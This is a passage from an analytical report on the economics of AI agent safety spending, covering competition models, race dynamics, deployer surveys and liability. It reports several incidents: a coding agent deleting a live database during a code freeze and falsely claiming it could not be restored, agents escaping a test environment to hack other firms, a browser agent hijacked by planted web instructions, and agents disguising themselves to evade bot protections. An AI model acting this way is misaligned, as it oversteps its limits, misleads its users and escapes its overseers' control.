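Tsoy also compares their investment with the level that maximizes market welfare, which is the industry's profit plus what consumers gain from buying its products. Let m be the number of deployers and γ the similarity of their products, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. Deployers exceed the market-welfare level if

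γ²(m − 1) + γ > 2.

At γ = 0.5, this takes eight or more deployers. Two deployers are never enough, however similar their products.

The table compares the total protection of each deployer's agent, k_m, with each benchmark. It applies Tsoy's formulas with γ = 0.5 and β = 1, in the case where deployers still add their own training.

| Deployers | Against the industry-profit level | Against the market-welfare level | Against a market with two deployers |
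|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% higher | 13% lower | the same |
| 8 | 83% higher | 1% higher | 28% lower |
| 20 | 171% higher | 8% higher | 49% lower |

Competition makes deployers invest more in safety than is optimal for the industry as a whole, but each agent still gets less protection as the market becomes more crowded. With more rivals, each deployer sells less and earns less per sale, so it gains less from preventing an error on each sale. Competition can therefore push investment above the industry's optimum without reducing the number of errors.

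The market-welfare measure also leaves out the direct harm that errors do to consumers, which Tsoy adds in an appendix. With eight deployers and γ = 0.5, the formula there implies that deployers invest too little if consumers lose more than about 3 cents for every dollar that avoidable errors cost the deployer. If consumers lose at least a dollar, deployers invest too little in this model no matter how many of them compete. The travel company's errors cost outsiders $1.50 for every dollar they cost the company.

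That conclusion assumes that training can prevent most of the harm. If much of it is unavoidable, better training can backfire slightly, because it lowers costs and so increases sales, and each extra sale brings some unavoidable harm. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and also assumes that AI does not allow one deployer to drive the others out of the market.

### The developer gets only part of the gain

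The developer's incentive is weaker. If it has half of the bargaining power, ρ = 0.5, and deployers pay a flat subscription, Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer collects about a quarter of the examples that would maximize industry profit. If it instead charges a per-use fee, with eight deployers and γ = 0.5, it collects about a sixth. A per-use fee raises the deployer's cost per sale, so the deployer loses more than the developer receives.

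As long as deployers add their own training, they fill the gap the developer leaves. Safety then costs more than it should, but the agents are no less safe, as with the 20 companies that planned three years ahead. Agents become less safe if the developer's best contribution would have exceeded everything the deployers want to buy for themselves. This is more likely when many deployers share a model, because the developer's work then helps more firms.

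All the deployers would gain if they jointly paid the developer to invest more in safety, but each negotiates its fee separately. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the developer could help. In this model, rival developers give deployers a better alternative, which lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Developers and deployers can each rely on the other to make a product safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a rule could encourage developers to do so. In their basic model, a developer first brings a product up to some level of safety and a deployer then adds more. Before either invests, the two firms agree on how to split the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. Each firm's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds.

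In one example with an equal split, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety, bringing it to 0.50, and each earns 0.1875. A regulator then requires the deployer's finished product to reach at least 0.49, which it already exceeds. The developer can now add nothing, because the deployer must make up the difference or leave the market. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the deployer's profit falls to about 0.005.

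The loss of safety is tiny here, but it can be as large as a quarter. With the same costs and an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. A minimum above 0.50 raises it, provided both firms still find the business worthwhile.

Weak rules backfire in the model of Laufer and colleagues but not in Tsoy's. Tsoy attributes the difference to their assumption of quadratic costs and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The cost assumption changes how a deployer responds to a worse AI model. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated deployer adds 0.25 whatever it receives, so a developer that supplies a worse AI model makes the final product worse and loses revenue. A weak rule removes that loss by forcing the deployer to make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, deployers compensate even without a rule, so a minimum below k_m changes nothing.

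The timing of the negotiation also matters. A developer that has already secured its share of revenue can cut its safety work without renegotiating, whereas in Tsoy's analysis the developer receives a lower fee for a worse model. Tsoy's assumptions probably fit the travel company better if it tests the finished agent against a target error rate. A deployer that runs the same checks on every model is closer to the one Laufer and colleagues describe.

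Setting minimum safety levels for both firms works much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises by a third, to 0.25. The firms could not achieve this with an informal promise, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the deployer would earn more by adding only 0.25. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some firms ask for regulation.

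### When speed wins the market

None of these models includes time. Suppose the travel company and a rival are both about to launch an agent that can rebook flights. Two more months of testing would cost little apart from the delay, and would prevent 1,000 errors at each company, saving each $40,000. But if only one company delays, the other takes $60,000 of profit from it. The table shows how much the travel company gains or loses, compared with both launching now.

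| | Rival tests | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Travel company tests | $40,000 | −$20,000 |
| Travel company launches now | $60,000 | $0 |

The travel company does better by launching now whatever its rival does, and the rival faces the same choice. Both therefore skip the tests, which leaves each $40,000 worse off than if both had run them and costs outsiders another $120,000.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that when one AI company cuts its safety work to develop faster, its rivals expect to finish lower in the race and have a reason to cut theirs too. The argument depends on a real advantage to being first. They acknowledge there may not be one, since a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. A company far ahead in the race also has less reason to trade safety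 for speed.

They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Similarly, if each travel company had to pay the full $100 per error, testing would save it $100,000, more than the $60,000 prize for launching first, so both would test.

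Firms compete for the same customers both in Tsoy's model and in a race. Competition raises safety spending when errors are expensive for the firm that makes them and the safer firm can therefore win business, but lowers it when the faster firm wins the business and others bear most of the harm. If an agent books an airline ticket for the wrong day, its deployer faces an angry customer and a refund, so competition may well encourage deployers to prevent such errors. The incentive is weaker for harms that Bengio and colleagues describe as diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

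There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more right away, but it increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

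The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Participants did not make significantly safer choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, when the players were tied, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 80% to 90% higher if the opponent had just made one. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. It was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis, and the estimate was in the opposite direction for players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves. The participants were also playing a short game and had no board, customers or regulator to answer to.

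Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a race among the leading developers could add to the risk of catastrophe. In the model, three developers each choose how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them would ruin all three, so each counts only part of the danger that its own speed creates. Acting separately, they pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months. A common rule in their joint interest would lengthen that period to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

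In this model, putting more computing power into safety is a poor substitute for slowing down. The racing developers use 5% of their computing power for safety. If a rule raised that to 25% for all of them, the probability of catastrophe would still be about 54%. A developer that slows down alone also achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly.

These numbers illustrate an argument and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and set the strength of competition so that developers would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore cannot show that real developers are racing. It also leaves customers out of the developers' payoff, which removes the main incentive for safety in Tsoy's model.

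### Developers ask for common rules

A company satisfied with the pace of competition would have little reason to ask for limits on every developer. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison (2026) reports that it had 1,324 signatures. The signatories state that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to the text quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

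*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories, and OpenAI issued a statement of support. The signatories know the pressures inside their companies better than outsiders do. But the letter asked only for the ability to slow down if that became necessary, so signing it did not commit any company to giving up revenue.

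Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading developers and let the government block dangerous training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

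Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large companies can benefit from rules that are expensive to follow. Compliance that costs $5 million takes 0.05% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year, but half of revenue for a startup that earns $10 million.

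Sacks had also told Amodei in September that developers did not need anyone's permission to slow down, according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*. This is true of a single company, and OpenAI paused its own training in July after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a company that stops briefly after an accident may still be unwilling to fall years behind. Companies that agree to slow down together may also break antitrust law, which exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to limit production. Saunders reports that the developers had asked for an antitrust bill.

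Some people without a commercial stake agree with the developers' account. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the developers to work together on pacing and said coordinated efforts were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

The requests are reasonable evidence that the leading developers face a collective problem over speed. They are much weaker evidence about whether a travel company spends enough on preventing wrong bookings, because the letter and Amodei's plan concern the development of very powerful models. Even if the developers would profit from the rules, that does not settle the matter, because in Laufer and colleagues' example, minimum standards for both firms raise their profits and double the safety of the product.

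Sacks objects that a bill written by Anthropic would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model and would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He accepts that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. A threshold that rose as the largest models grew would answer much of this objection and still bind Anthropic. Whether the bill's supporters would accept such a threshold would be better evidence of their motives than their request for a law.

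## What companies that deploy agents spend and which controls they have

Hardly anyone has measured how much deployers spend on safety. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly asked companies which controls they had, and several were run by firms that sell those controls. The UK government's surveys are the best starting point because the government doesn't sell controls, although these surveys cover all uses of AI, not just agents.

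### UK government surveys

The research firm Ipsos surveyed 2,112 UK businesses between August and December 2025 for the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a report by the UK's technology department (DSIT) and the Home Office. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices to manage AI risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no such plans.

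The 24% probably understates how many AI users have security practices, because businesses that are only considering AI have no AI tools to protect yet. Of all businesses, 21% had adopted an AI tool. Even if every business with security practices had adopted one, about 65% of adopters would still have reported no such practices.

Probably few of these tools were agents. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025, found that 16% used AI and only 7% of those used agents, or about one business in 90 overall. The share has probably grown since.

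The same survey's findings on human review are more reassuring. Among businesses that used AI, 84% had people check or contribute to its output at least to some extent, and only 2% had no checking. Checking is an appraisal cost, but it rarely has its own budget. If the travel company's employees spend part of each day reading the agent's bookings, the accounts will show only their wages. A company could therefore report no safety budget for AI and still spend a lot on checking its output.

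Managers at large companies are less confident that the checking happens. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. 45% of them believed that their employees used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable. Both surveys could be right if companies require checks that employees often skip.

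The breaches survey also suggests why a small business might spend little. Among businesses that had noticed a cyber breach or attack in the past year, the typical one put the cost of its most disruptive incident at £0, and only about one in twenty put it above £4,000. A business that expects such small losses has little selfish reason to buy an expensive control. But most of the incidents were phishing emails, and a business could lose far more through an agent that can make payments than through an email that nobody answers. The figures also exclude customers' losses.

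### Spending priorities and plans

The private surveys give a rough idea of companies' priorities, but not the share of AI spending that goes to safety. IBM (2026) and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April 2026. AI took just under 15% of their companies' IT budgets in 2025, and they expected it to take nearly 25% by 2027. IBM's summary does not report safety spending separately. Many of the executives might not have been able to separate it either, since 85% lacked full real-time visibility of their AI spending.

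Security seems to rank high among companies' AI investments. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 47% of respondents named security, privacy, governance and compliance as an area of heavy AI investment, more than named any other. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a VentureBeat survey of 107 companies that use software to coordinate agents. Their biggest investments were in monitoring and debugging (31%) and in security and permissions (30%). A month earlier, tools for building workflows had led the list, but the samples are so small that the change could easily be due to chance.

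DNSFilter, which sells software that blocks unwanted internet traffic, asked companies where their next security dollar would go. AI security and governance came first at 40.3%, followed by cloud security at 25.5%, according to *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control* (Pogorelec, 2026). A company underinvests in AI security if the next dollar spent on it would save more than a dollar. The survey question is close to this, but it only compares AI security with other security spending. If the next dollar would save 60 cents when spent on AI security and 40 cents when spent on cloud security, AI security would rank first even though neither was worth the money.

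IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* reports that 64% of organizations planned to raise security spending after a breach, and that 85% planned to after learning what the most advanced AI models could do in a cyberattack. IBM presents this as evidence that companies are starting to invest before an incident.

According to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*, the 64% refers to all 602 organizations in IBM's study, while the 85% refers only to the about 356 that answered a later survey and were aware of the new threats. The 85% therefore represents about 303 organizations, or half of the original sample. All of these organizations had already suffered a breach, so none was investing before its first incident.

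Even 64% is far above what Shaikh and Siponen found in the UK, where about 4% of firms increased security spending after their worst breach of the year. The gap is less surprising given that IBM asked firms about their plans and studied breaches that cost $4.99 million on average, while most breaches in the UK data cost very little.

### Policies, inventories and tests

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* found that only 32% of the organizations studied had a finished policy for governing AI. Another 33% were still writing one, and 35% had none. The report is based on 3,558 interviews that the Ponemon Institute, a research company, conducted about breaches that occurred between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM paid for the research and sells security products that the findings favour, as Emerging Europe notes.

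The table shows the share with each control in the 2025 and 2026 editions.

| Control | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval before AI is deployed | 45% | 38% |
| Technology for governing AI | 39% | 33% |
| Governance framework | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the AI fail) | 22% | 25% |

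The shares may have fallen because Ponemon studies different organizations each year, not because companies dropped controls as they adopted more AI. Five of the six shares fell by a similar amount, between five and seven points, and a slightly less careful set of companies in 2026 would produce the same pattern. Ponemon also doesn't choose its companies at random, and believes that its method favours those with mature security programs. Controls may therefore be rarer among companies in general, although nobody has tested this.

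Estimates of how many companies have an AI governance policy depend heavily on who answers. *Businesses boost AI spending as governance lags behind* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a survey of 185 leaders of business transformation programs, which an industry conference organizer ran between May and August 2026. In that survey, 46% had a policy, 27% had neither a policy nor plans for one, and nearly 60% planned to invest in agents over the next year.

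A policy achieves little if the company doesn't know which agents it has, and the evidence on whether companies know this is indirect. In IBM's survey of technology executives, 70% said that teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it. Among companies in the Vanson Bourne survey that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility or control, or losing track of what their agents had permission to do. ONS, the UK's statistics office, found that larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used AI, which makes sense because the owner of a small firm can ask everyone.

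Network data suggest that companies undercount the AI tools their employees use. Only 0.5% of DNSFilter's survey respondents said their employees used more than ten AI tools for work. When DNSFilter measured traffic from its customers' networks over two business days in August 2026, 15.2% of organizations had connected to more than ten AI vendors. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a connection can come from an AI feature inside an ordinary website, and the survey and the traffic data covered different groups of organizations.

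Surveys also count a control as present whether or not it works. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined automated checks that decide when an agent has finished a task. They found 47 faulty checks in their own catalogue, in code that had already passed review and shipped. Some would approve the work if the agent deleted the file it was supposed to produce, because a missing file contains no errors. One check meant to catch invented legal citations searched only for the kinds of citation on its reference list, so it passed an invented case from a source that was not on the list.

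Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the checks and then tested them on 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work. The checks approved none of these, but they wrongly approved 23.3% of work damaged in a new way. A travel company that tests its agent only on old errors could likewise get a perfect score and still miss almost a quarter of errors of a new kind.

### Stopping an agent

In the VentureBeat survey, 21% of companies controlled their agents' computing costs only by reading logs afterwards, so they couldn't stop a runaway agent in real time. Another 30% used spending limits built into their platform, and 25% had built their own system to intercept agents. The remaining quarter sent heavy work to cheaper models, which lowers costs but doesn't stop a runaway agent. The share of companies with no way to stop one in real time could therefore be closer to 46%.

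The sample is small, so the true share of companies relying only on logs could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. Still, this may be the survey evidence that comes closest to showing private underinvestment, because the company itself pays the whole computing bill and a limit built into the platform costs very little to switch on. A company gains almost nothing by leaving the limit off, unless stopping a task halfway would do more damage than the extra spending.

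Some products make it harder to stop an agent. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued at the end of 2025, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four, including IBM's watsonx, had none that the researchers could find. Some business platforms only let a company stop all of its agents at once, which makes an employee less likely to stop one that is merely behaving oddly.

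### What an extra control would save

IBM's survey of technology executives comes closest to measuring the benefit of controls. The surveyed companies reported an average of 54 agent incidents in the previous year, and those that built controls into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents than those that relied on manual governance. IBM sells technology and consulting for building in such controls.

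Suppose built-in controls would prevent a quarter of the 54 incidents, or about 13.5 a year. They would save a company $6,750 a year if each incident costs $500, or $675,000 if each costs $50,000. IBM's summary gives neither the cost of an incident nor the price of the controls, so it cannot show whether companies should buy more controls.

IBM defines an incident as an unintended or harmful event that a person had to correct. This includes both internal failures, such as a wrong booking that an employee fixes before payment, and external ones. About nine of the 54 incidents took more than four hours to contain, and 37% of those exposed data or breached security, which would be more than three per company per year. IBM's data-breach study must have counted very different things, because only 21% of its organizations, all of which had suffered a breach, reported any security incident involving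 an AI model or application.

The 25% difference in incidents is also hard to attribute to the controls. IBM reports that companies with built-in controls deploy 16 times as many agents. If both comparisons refer to whole companies, those with built-in controls have about 95% fewer incidents per agent. Controls alone probably don't explain a difference that large. These companies may use many simple agents for routine work, or have better engineers.

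The data-breach study appears to offer stronger evidence for access controls, which limit who and what can use an AI system. Among organizations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI, while 40% of all organizations in the study had them. Taken at face value, these figures imply that about 32% of organizations without access controls had AI incidents, compared with 4% of those with them.

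A difference of that size, if real, would justify a lot of spending. But a company that has just suffered an AI breach is likely to judge its access controls inadequate, even if it thought them adequate before. The two questions may also have used different standards, since a company can have access controls that are not "proper".

IBM also reports that breaches cost $225,622 less, on average, at organizations with good identity and access management. For a company with a 5% chance of a breach each year, access management saves about $11,000 a year if it only reduces the cost of a breach, and about $130,000 if it also halves the chance of one. IBM's study cannot show which case is right because it included only organizations that had a breach, which leaves out companies whose controls prevented one.

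### What developers disclose

A deployer could avoid some of this guesswork if developers published how well their safety measures worked. For 25 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found nothing on testing by outsiders. Only four had safety documentation for the agent itself and not just the underlying model. Developers of agent-building platforms often leave the safeguards to the customer. Neither has all the information needed to choose them, because the developer can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model.

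Developers mostly document the controls that business customers ask for. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had some documented compliance standard, such as a data security certificate. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests so that websites could verify where they came from. At least six agents imitated human visitors to get past websites' bot protections, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Signed requests mainly benefit website owners, who pay the developer nothing, so social underinvestment is a plausible reason they are rare.

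Safety ratings of the developers are also discouraging. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic ranked first of the nine companies with a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The grades combine governance and transparency with technical work, and they don't measure how often a model makes mistakes in tasks such as booking a hotel.

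Anthropic publishes long reports on the risks from its models and lets METR review parts of them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so outside review can lead to at least some correction.

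Even a well-supported finding of low risk would not show that Anthropic spends enough on safety. The risk could be low because the models' abilities are limited, in which case the same spending could become inadequate as the models improve.

### Failures and who paid for them

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was using it to build. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, known as a code freeze. The deleted data included records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it himself.

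Replit had relied on the agent to obey an instruction when it could have blocked the agent's access to the live database. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and offered Lemkin a refund. Replit also announced that it would automatically separate live databases from development databases and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code.

A refund is an external failure cost, while separating the databases is a prevention cost. Replit announced the separation within days, which suggests that it was cheap relative to the damage a deletion could do. Replit therefore probably underinvested by its own standard. The underinvestment looks more obvious in hindsight than it was, though, because before the accident the separation would have been one of many possible improvements.

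In 2025, security researchers found several ways to hijack Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. Comet could follow instructions planted in a web page, and a specially written web address could extract data from services the user had connected. By finding these flaws, the researchers effectively did some of Perplexity's appraisal work. Staufer and colleagues note that Comet did not ask for approval at sensitive steps, and they found no documentation that the agent was isolated from the rest of the user's system. Perplexity published research on blocking planted instructions.

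The OpenAI agents that hacked into other companies in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment and were not serving customers. A test environment is an appraisal control, which companies use to find errors, but this one gave the agents the opportunity to carry out the hacks.

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of lapse in its August 2026 risk report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. Anthropic had presumably already paid for a monitoring system, so the lapse may have been a failure to use it on those agents.

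The table sorts the three failures outside Anthropic into the categories used for the travel company.

| Failure | Missing or inadequate control | Company's own cost | Possible loss to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a live database | Prevention: separate databases | External failure: refund and investigation | Lemkin's time and disrupted work |
| Outsiders can hijack Comet | Prevention: approvals and isolation | Internal failure: repairs, if researchers found the flaws before any attacker | Stolen data, if an attacker found them first |
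| OpenAI's agents escape a test | Appraisal: a secure test environment | External failure: paused training | Repairs and investigations at the hacked companies |

The companies publicly described some of their fixes, but didn't say what the fixes cost or how often the same error would have happened again without them. We can therefore name the missing control in each case, but can't calculate how much it would have saved per dollar.

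### When controls slow companies down

Companies also complain of too much control. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 executives responsible for AI between April and June 2026, and 75% said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action based on AI, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% said AI projects needed faster approval for their company to stay competitive.

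Of the 87% of executives who wanted faster approval, 91% also wanted their company to become more effective at approving, monitoring and controlling AI. That means about 79% of all respondents wanted both, so these executives are not necessarily asking for less safety. Some approval processes are probably slow for reasons that don't prevent errors. In IBM's survey, only 61% said their company had set out clearly and consistently who could make decisions about AI. If a request is delayed because nobody knows who should sign it, the company loses money without making its agents safer.

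UK businesses seem less troubled. In DSIT's interviews in 2025, most said their concerns about trusting AI had not prevented or delayed their use of it. A transport or storage business interviewed for the breaches survey warned that security measures can go too far and make a company less competitive, but it was talking about security in general.

A delay can also be worth its cost. Suppose the travel company's review delays a new AI model by a month, and the model would have halved the agent's errors. At the private optimum of 5,000 errors a year, the delay causes about 208 extra errors, which cost the company about $8,300. But the review might catch a fault like the one in the bad update described earlier, which caused about 4,100 errors in 30 days and cost the company $164,000. Ignoring the reviewers' wages, the delay is worthwhile if there is more than about a 5% chance that the new model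 has such a fault and the review catches it.

An executive at the travel company would report a delay to IBM whether the chance was 1% or 20%. IBM could find out whether the review was excessive only by asking how many faults it had caught and what they would have cost.

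## Liability for harm done by agents

Liability turns externalized harm into an external failure cost only to the extent that victims get paid. If a court makes the travel company compensate outsiders in full, even the itinerary checks it had refused to buy would save it money.

### How damages change the company's budget

Without liability, an error costs the travel company $40, and the company's best safety budget is $100,000 a year. If outsiders recover a quarter of their losses, an error costs the company $55, and its best budget rises to $134,521. With full recovery, the company bears the whole $100 loss and spends the social optimum of $216,228.

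| Share of losses that outsiders recover | Company's cost per error | Safety spending | Errors per year | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40 | $100,000 | 5,000 | $600,000 |
| 25% | $55 | $134,521 | 4,264 | $560,922 |
| 50% | $70 | $164,575 | 3,780 | $542,539 |
| 100% | $100 | $216,228 | 3,162 | $532,456 |

The last column excludes legal costs. It also excludes damages, which move money from the company to outsiders without changing the total. When outsiders recover a quarter of their losses, the gap in spending closes by only 30%, but the company's extra controls deliver 58% of the possible savings because the first ones prevent the most errors per dollar.

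### Negligence and strict liability

The table assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for every error, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. A common test of reasonable care is the Hand formula, set out by the American judge Learned Hand in 1947. Under this test, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

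The itinerary checks cost the company $70 per prevented error but save it $40, so their net cost is $30. That is less than the $60 they save outsiders, so the company is negligent if it leaves them out. A court that overlooked the company's own savings would compare $70 with $60 and wrongly excuse the company.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares how the two rules affect a firm's behavior. If courts make no mistakes and victims always claim, both rules lead to the right amount of care. The travel company spends $216,228 under either rule, because that amount minimizes its total bill under strict liability and is the least it can spend to avoid paying damages under negligence. The remaining 3,162 errors cause outsiders $189,737 in losses a year, which the company pays under strict liability and outsiders bear under negligence.

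Who bears the remaining loss affects how much the company uses its agent. In Shavell's example, taxi drivers who take due care still hit some pedestrians. Under negligence they owe nothing for these accidents, so fares are too low and people take too many rides. For the travel company, the remaining errors cost outsiders an average of 19 cents per task. If the company earns 10 cents more on a typical booking by using the agent instead of an employee, it will use the agent under negligence and the employee under strict liability. The employee is the better choice for society, leaving aside the employee's own mistakes.

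Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply. In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), Shavell points out that under strict liability a court needs to measure only the harm. To apply negligence correctly, it must also know how much care the firm took and how much would have been best. Some care, such as reviewers reading a booking before approving it, is almost impossible to see from outside, so a negligence rule gives the company little reason to ensure it.

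Strict liability can make victims careless. A customer who expects full compensation has less reason to read the dates on a confirmation screen. Courts can reduce this problem by refusing damages to careless customers. But Shavell proved that no liability rule based on how careful each side was can lead both sides to take the right amount of care and also engage in the activity the right amount. That would require the company and the customer to each bear the whole loss.

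Liability matters less when victims are customers who know how risky each seller is, since they can avoid the risky ones, and more when customers know only the average risk. In Shavell's example, diners who cannot tell clean restaurants from dirty ones will not pay extra for a clean kitchen, so no restaurant gains by improving. Customers of booking agents are probably in a similar position, because few could compare two companies' error rates. Some victims may not be the travel company's customers at all, such as a hotel that holds a room for a guest who never comes.

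### Why victims recover less than they lose

Many victims never claim because they never notice the error. If half of the travel company's victims notice an error and half of those get compensation, victims as a group recover a quarter of their losses. A court could restore the company's incentive by awarding four times the $60 loss, or $240, for each successful claim, but ordinary damages cover only the claimant's own loss.

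Even a customer who notices a $60 loss will rarely hire a lawyer over it. Class actions can solve this by combining thousands of small claims, and government lawsuits can cover people who would never sue. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI providers, told Axios that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general" (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*).

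When victims recover only a small share of their losses, a firm's incentive to take care can weaken much less under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the travel company is liable for all its errors if it falls short of reasonable care and for none if it meets that standard. Meeting the standard then saves it money if victims recover more than 15% of their losses. If they recover a quarter, the company would spend the full $216,228 on care under negligence but only $134,521 under strict liability.

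This advantage disappears if the company pays only for errors that reasonable care would have prevented, as courts normally require. Under that rule, if a quarter of losses are recovered, the company falls short of the standard of care and spends $134,521 under negligence too.

Victims may also struggle to prove what caused their loss. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, notes that it is often unclear whether negligence caused an AI system to do harm or the harm would have happened anyway. When the travel company spends $100,000, it makes 5,000 errors, and about 3,162 of them would have happened even with reasonable care. The chance that carelessness caused any one error is therefore only 37%. If nothing else distinguishes the errors and a court requires proof that carelessness was more likely than not the cause, every victim loses, and negligence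 law has no effect on the company.

Herbosch suggests borrowing a solution from medical malpractice, where some courts award damages in proportion to the probability that the doctor's mistake caused the harm. Each of the 5,000 victims would get 37% of $60, or about $22. The total would equal the harm that carelessness caused, and if everyone claimed, the company would have reason to spend the full $216,228.

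Sometimes the event itself is enough to show fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court could infer fault without examining the car's software. A hotel booked for the wrong week is weaker evidence of fault, because careful companies make that mistake too.

Contracts limit recovery further. According to an insurance industry report cited in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026), standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. Suppose the travel company pays its developer $60,000 a year, and a faulty model update causes the 4,100 errors described earlier, which cost the company $164,000. The company could recover at most $60,000, so the developer would have too little reason to test its updates. The cap doesn't bind bystanders, who never signed the contract, but a firm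 may be unable to pay them a very large award.

Reasonable care for agents is also not yet well defined. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they consider AI socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence while safety norms are still emerging. If judges take industry practice as the standard, and every travel company spends $100,000, negligence law won't lead any of them to spend more. But judges don't have to accept industry practice. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, Hand himself ruled that a whole industry can lag behind reasonable care.

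A standard can also be too strict. If courts required the travel company to spend $400,000, it would comply, because that would be cheaper than paying for every error. The total cost to everyone would then be $600,000 a year, the same as with no liability.

### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

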